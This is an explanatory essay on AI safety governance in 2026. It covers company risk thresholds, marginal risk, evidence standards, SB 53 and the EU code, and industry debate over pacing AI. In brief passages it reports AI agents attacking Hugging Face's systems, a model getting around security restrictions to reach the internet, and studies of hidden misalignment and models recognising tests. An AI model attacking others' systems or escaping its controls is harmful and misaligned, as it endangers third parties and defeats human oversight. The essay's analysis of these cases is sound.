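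Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders, advised by a safety group, would decide whether the model had reached "High". In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The framework has no rule for an interval that includes both no effect and a large one. The company would need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release only if the leaders chose "High". In practice, OpenAI has leaned towards caution in doubtful cases, as it did with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-6 Astra.

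Under Meta's 2025 framework, the most important comparison is between the 9 students who succeeded with the new model and the 8 who succeeded with the free one. The new model would fall well short of Meta's critical threshold, because a threat scenario does not depend on "this particular model" if a rival's model makes it almost as easy. Meta would also have to judge whether the uplift was significant enough to bar release under its lower "high" threshold. If Meta decided it was not, it could let anybody download the model.

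A larger trial would resolve only part of this. With ten times as many students and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.1 and 2.0. OpenAI's leaders would then know that the model helped, but would still have to decide whether the help was "meaningful". Meta would still see almost no difference between the new model and the one people could already download.

### Absolute and marginal risk

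Absolute risk is all the danger a model poses, while marginal risk is what it adds to a baseline. Marginal risk is easier to measure, because comparing two success rates doesn't require knowing how many people will attempt an attack. But companies choose different baselines. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic asks whether a model replaces experts that a team with only the best AI of 2023 would need. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Meta's definition allows a comparison with whatever exists now. A current baseline rises each time any company releases a stronger model, so the same improvement over using the internet alone can count as a smaller marginal risk every year.

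Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to rivals' models as a baseline. The argument for doing so is that if a terrorist can already download a model that gives the same help, blocking the request prevents little harm and inconveniences honest users.

To apply this argument, a company must show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add no meaningful risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, because developers struggle to assess even their own models and keep some safeguards secret. A terrorist might also be unaware of the rival's model, find it harder to use, or do more damage with both models than with either alone.

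Shared evidence could improve the first two judgements, because an outside group could run the same tests on both models and try to break both sets of safeguards. The third depends on the type of harm. The argument is most convincing when a model that anyone can download gives an attacker the same help. It is much weaker for loss of control and for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model could double the danger.

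Small increases can also accumulate. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by a tenth and call the change marginal, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the comparison to set a minimum, so a new railway system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. An AI company, by contrast, could justify becoming less safe by comparing its model with that of its least careful rival.

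### When a competitor relaxes its safeguards

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit clause on lowering safeguards in response to another developer. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the facts and that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions limit how far OpenAI's standards can fall, but they do less to limit a decline across the industry, because a third company could use OpenAI's new level as its own baseline.

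Anthropic's original policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, which let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent measures. The current policy, which weakened the commitment, says the previous version bound Anthropic regardless of what other developers did. That overstates how firm the commitment was, because the previous version already had this exception.

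Version 3.4 replaces the clause with promises that depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. It doesn't promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Its stated reason for leaving that gap is that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whether that would happen is partly a factual question about how quickly rivals would catch up and how much a careful leader influences them.

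Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept its statement that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company uses them.

When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members. The company must explain what it knows about competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outsiders could then check its claims about rivals, which they cannot do if a company adjusts its safeguards without saying so.

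### Why enough evidence depends on the cost of error

Phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize" don't specify how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can decide how much is enough without making a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

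In the invented trial, a company that declares the model below the threshold risks helping a murderer, while one that declares it above the threshold risks blocking biologists who have legitimate work. Two companies that weigh these mistakes differently can disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold, even if both accept every number from the trial. Their disagreement looks factual because both are describing what the model can do.

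In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that such judgements also affect the data. Her main case was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers years apart reported different numbers of tumours. Some growths were borderline. Calling them harmless risked missing a danger to people, while calling them cancerous risked needless regulation.

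AI tests have borderline cases too. Suppose five more students with the new model, and one more with only the internet, produced plans that were missing just one step. If the graders accept these plans, the scores change from 9 and 6 to 14 and 7, so the model doubles the success rate instead of raising it by half, even though the students' work is the same.

### Reporting probabilities instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the main reply in 1956, arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. This is useful in practice because people use the same finding for different purposes, and a scientist cannot foresee them all. Weather forecasters report probabilities, and fruit growers and road authorities decide for themselves how high a probability calls for action.

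Rudner had anticipated the reply, writing that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the scientist can report a range, and small errors in a probability seldom change what anyone should do, whereas declaring a model safe or unsafe can change it completely.

Douglas's argument is harder to answer, because testers must decide how to score borderline plans before they can calculate any probability. They can publish both scores, or agree on a scoring rule before the trial, and readers can then see how much the choice matters. But testers also have to decide which tasks to test, how much computing power to give the model, and when to stop looking for a better result, and they cannot publish the result of every possible choice. Even so, reporting probabilities would remove many of the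 value judgements from the results and make others visible.

The companies' procedures pose a more practical difficulty for Jeffrey's reply, which assumes that one group estimates the risk and another decides what to do about it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide both whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Outside reviewers can criticise the assessment but make neither decision. At OpenAI, a group of staff advises and the leaders decide. A leader who wants to launch a product can therefore do so by saying the evidence is sufficient.

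The published assessments also use words where Jeffrey would want numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is "very unlikely". It gives four narrower arguments for this, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on the first and last arguments, and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean less than 1% and one who takes it to mean less than 10% could both accept the report and reach opposite decisions.

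Adding numbers would also expose a factual question about how much the four arguments overlap. If each argument independently reduced the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would reduce them by a factor of 81. If all four depended on models not noticing tests, the combined reduction could be little more than a factor of three. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognize tests without anyone detecting it among the assessment's limitations. Another company could accept all of Anthropic's findings and disagree only about how much the arguments overlap, which experiments could then address.

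### Whether governments should wait for evidence

Governments also have to decide when they know enough to act. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in *Science* in July 2025, argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. It recommends that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith, and monitor harm once models are in use.

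Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demands for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. They recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while delaying regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, because researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, and because companies control much of the information about their own models. They propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study risks.

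The two papers are closer in position than their titles suggest, since both recommend regulation that produces evidence. They differ in emphasis on how much proof a government should require before it also restricts what companies may build or release.

The biology and cyber tests support Casper and colleagues' point about skewed evidence. Testing a model on a simulated network is quick and cheap, while the laboratory trial with novices was slow and inconclusive. A government that waited for clear results would restrict cyber capabilities long before biological ones, even if the biological danger were greater. Casper and colleagues could also cite the limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

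One drawback of acting early is that rules written before the evidence is available may target the wrong thing. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. Anthropic could correct its mistake by publishing a new version of the policy, but a legislature usually takes longer to change a law.

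A reasonable standard would therefore require less proof for rules that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as disclosure, than for rules that halt a product. It would still be hard to decide what to do about a danger that could cause irreversible harm before anyone had collected good evidence. Better measurement of how fast capabilities grow would show how likely such a danger is, but how much a society should give up to guard against it is a question of values.

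### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It followed a report by a state working group, of which Bommasani was a lead writer. The law mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

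The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also set measurable risk tiers and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs.

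Together, the two sets of rules require companies to write down their thresholds, assess severe risks, describe their safeguards and report incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with both. The document follows the European structure closely, with risk tiers for the four named risks and a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the company still relies mainly on its own thresholds.

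Both rules leave the most disputed choices to each company: how much uplift makes a model dangerous, what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. California's SB 53 does define a catastrophe, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so an attack that killed 100 people would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's. Anthropic handles the legal definition in separate documents and reserves "catastrophic" in its own policy for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

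SB 53 also lets the state enforce promises that companies make voluntarily, which may discourage them from promising much. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The European rules could become stricter in practice, because the AI Office can question whether a company's tiers and safeguards are adequate, and its decisions might gradually create a common standard.

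Both sets of rules partly address marginal risk. SB 53 excludes danger from information already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a developer cannot claim the exclusion because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. Williams and colleagues read the European code as allowing a company to consider downloadable models when deciding how well to protect its own from theft, but they find it unclear whether the code allows such comparisons for safeguards against misuse.

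SB 53's definition of a frontier model may not keep up with the technology. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so some very capable models may fall outside the law's reporting rules. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk is lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

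Developers could also agree on thresholds among themselves, as Pachocki has proposed. OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

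## The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Frontier developers had been arguing in public since July 2026 about whether anyone should adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They had to decide this before they could agree on where to set a common limit.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the request was for a way to slow AI if necessary, so people who disagreed about whether to slow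 down now could all sign it. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who privately worries about the pace of AI can learn from the list of signatories that hundreds of people at rival companies worry too, and that they know of one another's concern.

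In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

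Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists four possible agreements, from most to least feasible in Amodei's view: a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or even a pause.

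Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella broadly supported Amodei's direction. Zuckerberg replied that each company should make its own models safe, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies the chips, said the industry needed no new laws. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful labs from one country write the rules.

The table sorts the leaders' main arguments by the source of disagreement each depends on most. The quotations and paraphrases come mostly from Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

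| Leader | Main argument | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | AI is improving faster than safety work, and extra time would greatly reduce the risk | Facts |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is an immense challenge | Priors |
| Altman, OpenAI | Safety work slows progress, and the cost is worth paying | Values |
| Nadella, Microsoft | AI must stay under human control, and a handful of companies must not control the effort | Values |
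| Gomez, Cohere | A few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules | Values and incentives |
| Musk, xAI | Rivals who review each other's models have a reason to find faults | Incentives |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Customers and liability already push companies towards safety | Incentives |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded standards body should test models | Standard of proof |
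| Huang, Nvidia | A company should stop when it notices that its product is unsafe, and otherwise run fast | Standard of proof |

Most of these arguments also contain a factual claim. Altman says that monitoring and safety cases have "significant costs" in speed, while Huang calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. Companies could narrow this disagreement by recording how many weeks each safeguard added to a model's development. The records would show whether safeguards slow development, but Altman and Huang could still disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

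### Whether customers and courts already reward safety

Zuckerberg argues against a coordinated slowdown by claiming that customers and legal liability already make companies careful enough for each to set its own pace. His argument is easier to test than most.

Researchers could test the claim about customers by offering business buyers three AI agents, each with an independently measured safety record. The first sometimes ignores its user's instructions. The second obeys its user but sometimes breaks into strangers' computers to finish a job. The third does neither and costs more. If buyers paid extra to avoid both faults, that would strongly support Zuckerberg's argument. If they paid only to avoid disobedience, the market would be rewarding usefulness to the customer but not the protection of strangers.

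Real sales could provide a second test. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Business customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before that date were probably similar to those whose contracts came up just after, so comparing their renewal rates would help show how customers reacted. OpenAI would have to share the figures, and new models released in the same weeks could make the result harder to interpret.

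Insurance prices would be evidence about liability. If courts make unsafe companies pay, insurers should charge less to a company whose agents break their limits less often. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but thinks companies need regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

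Zuckerberg also cites Meta's decision to delay its AI agent Muse because of safety and security concerns, without asking its rivals to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). The delay shows that a company can sometimes wait on its own. But Muse is a consumer product, and the argument from market forces is strongest when a product's faults would mainly affect the company's own customers. The delay is weaker evidence about whether a company would hold back a research model that no customer ever sees, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

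Even if customers punish every fault they notice, companies may move too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race for the commercial lead while all facing the same possible catastrophe. The lab that gets ahead keeps the profit, but some of the danger its speed creates falls on everyone else. Suppose that speeding up would earn a company $20 billion and add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. If the company can lose no more than its value of $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $10 billion, so it speeds up.

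In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs pass through rapid AI takeoff in 18 months. A common rule on the share of resources they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months. These figures depend on the chosen assumptions and matter less than the direction of the effect. In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder, contrary to Zuckerberg's view that competition supplies enough caution. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

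One of Gan's results is more favorable to Meta. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But Zuckerberg's proposal to give people very capable AI is a much weaker form of openness. Meta's chief scientist also signed a letter that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim that every lab can set a safe pace for itself.

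### Who gains from a warning

Critics of Amodei suspect that his warnings help his business. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Quartz read his January essay partly as a "positioning statement". InfoQ quotes an internet user who accuses both leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, of wanting federal protection before they have to compete with Google, open-source developers and China. According to this user, Anthropic wants something like a bank charter, and OpenAI wants a freeze before its money runs out.

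The people who reassure the public also have a commercial interest. Huang advised AI companies to "run as fast as they can", and Nvidia sells more chips if they do. Zuckerberg argued that market forces would make AI agents safe, and Meta launched an agent that same month.

Comparing motives settles little, because each side has one. The details of the rules a company requests are better evidence. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for a national law that overrode stricter state laws and protected any company that complied. Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued.

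OpenAI's proposals from June fit the suspicion better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. An innocent explanation is that lawyers can draft a preemption clause quickly, while nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks, but preemption is also the part of the proposals that would help OpenAI soonest.

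Amodei's proposals could still favour Anthropic. A company that already has embedded evaluators would have to change least under a rule requiring them. His "race to the top", in which a company presses others to copy careful practices by showing that they are possible, also makes commercial success look like a contribution to safety. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers the best of those practices far from adequate.

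Competition law complicates any agreement among rivals. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even where cooperation would be legal. An agreement to pause development at a certain threshold carries more legal risk than joint testing, because competitors who jointly hold back products can look like a cartel. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance in 2024.

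Amodei now wants the US government to let companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Gomez replied that a few companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that an American waiver would not settle the antitrust question in Europe. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before working on safety. Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals but does not stop one company from deciding alone to wait, which matters when a company blames the law for its own speed.

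### Two labs with private warnings

Suspicion about motives can also weaken honest warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses two competing labs. Each has a private early warning system that produces evidence about the danger of its AI. Each lab then chooses whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

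The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its current state after the conditions that put it there have changed. Here, the labs keep racing even when the warnings become compelling, because each fears losing its position and will act only if the risk is very high.

This example of how the trap could work uses numbers that are not from the paper. Suppose a safety project costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost the lab $20 billion. The project is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 5%. But a lab that acts alone also loses $4 billion by falling behind its rival, so for that lab the chance must be above 25%. If both labs receive evidence that the chance is 15%, both would gain from acting together, but neither will act first.

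The second result explains why sharing evidence can fail to show each lab that the other has reason to act. A lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger by disclosing its most alarming findings and keeping the others private. The rival knows this and discounts whatever it receives.

How much the rival should discount a warning depends on what it thinks the lab left out. In the earlier example, a dangerous model fails a sabotage test half the time and a safe one fails a tenth of the time, so a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the lab runs the test ten times and reports a failure if it finds at least one, a dangerous model leads to a report 99.9% of the time and a safe one 65% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.5 with ten runs and 1.04 with thirty, at which point the report is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.

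The full record could even reverse the conclusion. One failure in exactly ten runs is about 40 times more probable if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A rival that sees only the one failed run cannot tell whether the lab found something alarming or hid nine reassuring results. Once a lab has a reputation for choosing its results in this way, rivals will see even its warnings about a real emergency as a tactic.

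The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. This supports Musk's suggestion that competitors get a week or two to examine each other's new models, and it counts against heavily redacted reports, even honest ones. The paper's model also helps explain a weakness in Musk's plan. Rivals would be good at finding faults but would have a reason to exaggerate them, so the company under review would need to be able to check the reviewers' evidence too.

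A warning can do harm even when everybody believes it. A company that proves its new model can break into well-defended networks also reveals that the model is very capable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes how a rival may respond to this news by making its next research investment sooner. If a company's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely on balance. Outside rewards can remove that guarantee, because a company may then issue warnings that speed up its rival more than they help defenders. Governments that want more warnings should therefore be careful about paying or praising companies for each one.

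### What Anthropic gave up in November

Actions that set a company back should be harder to fake than warnings. On 30 November, Amodei announced two such actions. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to deal with safety and security concerns. It would also try a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it would not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

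The waiting period is a small version of a rule that Amodei wants in law. He proposes starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend considerably. The wait is meant to prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts building its successor as soon as its own training ends, and to give people time to study each model before it starts that work.

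The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Measure | Lifland's estimated delay | Gould and Bostock's estimated delay to superintelligence |
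|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but this effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both sets of figures come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty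 is large. Still, none of the estimates comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

These figures measure how much the world gains from the delays, not how much Anthropic loses. A late model could lose a company customers and revenue even if it postponed dangerous AI by only two days. Anthropic's loss is the relevant measure for judging its sincerity, and the company has not published it. Its investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that the announcement was not an obvious sacrifice.

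An action is evidence of a belief only if people who lack the belief would be less likely to take it. Suppose a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would adopt Anthropic's measures 80% of the time, and one that mainly wanted a good reputation would do so 40% of the time. Adopting the measures would then have a likelihood ratio of 2. If a company kept to a 90-day wait while a rival overtook it, the ratio might be 20, because few companies would let a rival overtake them just to protect their reputation.

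The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal has two possible explanations. Anthropic may want the longer wait but fear the disadvantage of adopting it alone, as the labs do in the hysteresis trap. Or it may be willing to support a strict law only because it expects Congress never to pass it. Anthropic could help people tell which is true by promising to wait 60 days if two named rivals do the same. This promise would carry little risk if Anthropic wants the longer wait, but if it doesn't, its rivals could accept and commit it to 60 days.

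*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect such modest steps. Its model predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, will not by itself change a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It could speed the race up if each player rates its own chances above its rival's, because greater danger then gives each more reason to stay ahead. A warning shot slows the race only if it leads to rules, such as new liability, that change what the players stand to gain or lose. The Hugging Face attack fits this prediction fairly well so far. It changed what several leaders said and some of what their companies did, but by the AI Futures Project's estimates, these changes have gained very little time.

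### OpenAI's reply

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

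A company could therefore obey either Anthropic's rule or OpenAI's while breaking the other. Anthropic's waiting period would control how soon a model can help build the next one, whatever its ability. OpenAI's limits would allow fast progress below each capability threshold, but a developer would have to prove that people can still monitor a model before it passes the threshold.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their proposal, like Pachocki's before it, did not say where the first limit should be. It also did not say who would check that companies obey the limit or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, called the post a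 fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a limit restrains a company only if someone else decides when to raise it. But it is too harsh on the principle of adjustable limits, since safety rules in other industries also change as knowledge improves.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after one of them got around its security restrictions and reached the internet. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Because a specific failure prompted it, the pause is weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to slow down when nothing has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, although companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

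Other developers have not joined either scheme, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get them all to agree. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed.

### Pace, pause or race

Some people who share Amodei's fears disagree with his remedy. Amodei rejects a pause, but Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Others accept that the danger is serious and conclude that responsible companies, or democratic countries, must develop powerful AI first.

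Part of the disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that the slowdown therefore has to include China. Amodei's domestic measures might be enough if a few months of extra work would suffice, but they cannot be if Lifland is right about the time required.

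The length of the lead is easier to measure. On AISI's cyber tests, two Chinese models trailed by only four to seven months, so a slowdown of one or two years could erase the lead if American companies alone observed it. Amodei would try to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

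Whether China would agree is more a matter of judgement. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest sign that the two governments can agree on something. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the competition with China is not really a race and that the United States would gain little from racing.

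Delay also leads to deaths if AI would otherwise bring cures sooner. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also says companies are getting only 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide, so people could still gain a great deal from it if progress stopped. Economists could test that claim by measuring how much more productive hospitals and firms become when they use their existing models more fully.

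How much the benefits lost to a delay matter depends heavily on a person's prior estimate of the risk. Suppose a year's delay would postpone cures that would have saved a million people. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 experiment ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. If a delay removed a tenth of that risk, it would almost break even, and a better estimate of the benefits could change a sceptic's mind. The worried forecasters' median was 20%. Removing a tenth of that risk would cut it by 2 percentage points, 160 times the required reduction, so even a large error in the estimate of lives saved would not change their conclusion.

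Leaders also disagree about who should set the pace. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but wanted countries, universities and other companies to take part. Hassabis's standards body would get its money from the industry it tests, modelled on the organisation that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but supports it because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. Someone who fears concentrated power most may consider any of these arrangements worse than the race. Better evidence about misalignment could change that person's view, but only if it showed that the AI itself was more dangerous than whoever was in charge of slowing it down.

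## What a scientific panel can and cannot settle

Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits on AI development that change with the evidence, but each has a commercial reason to interpret that evidence in its own favour. A scientific assessment could offer a more neutral interpretation. In it, experts state what they know about a question, how confident they are and where they disagree. International groups published three such reviews of AI safety in 2026, and governments have used similar work for decades to decide what to do about the ozone layer and the climate.

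### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It covers evidence that appeared before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

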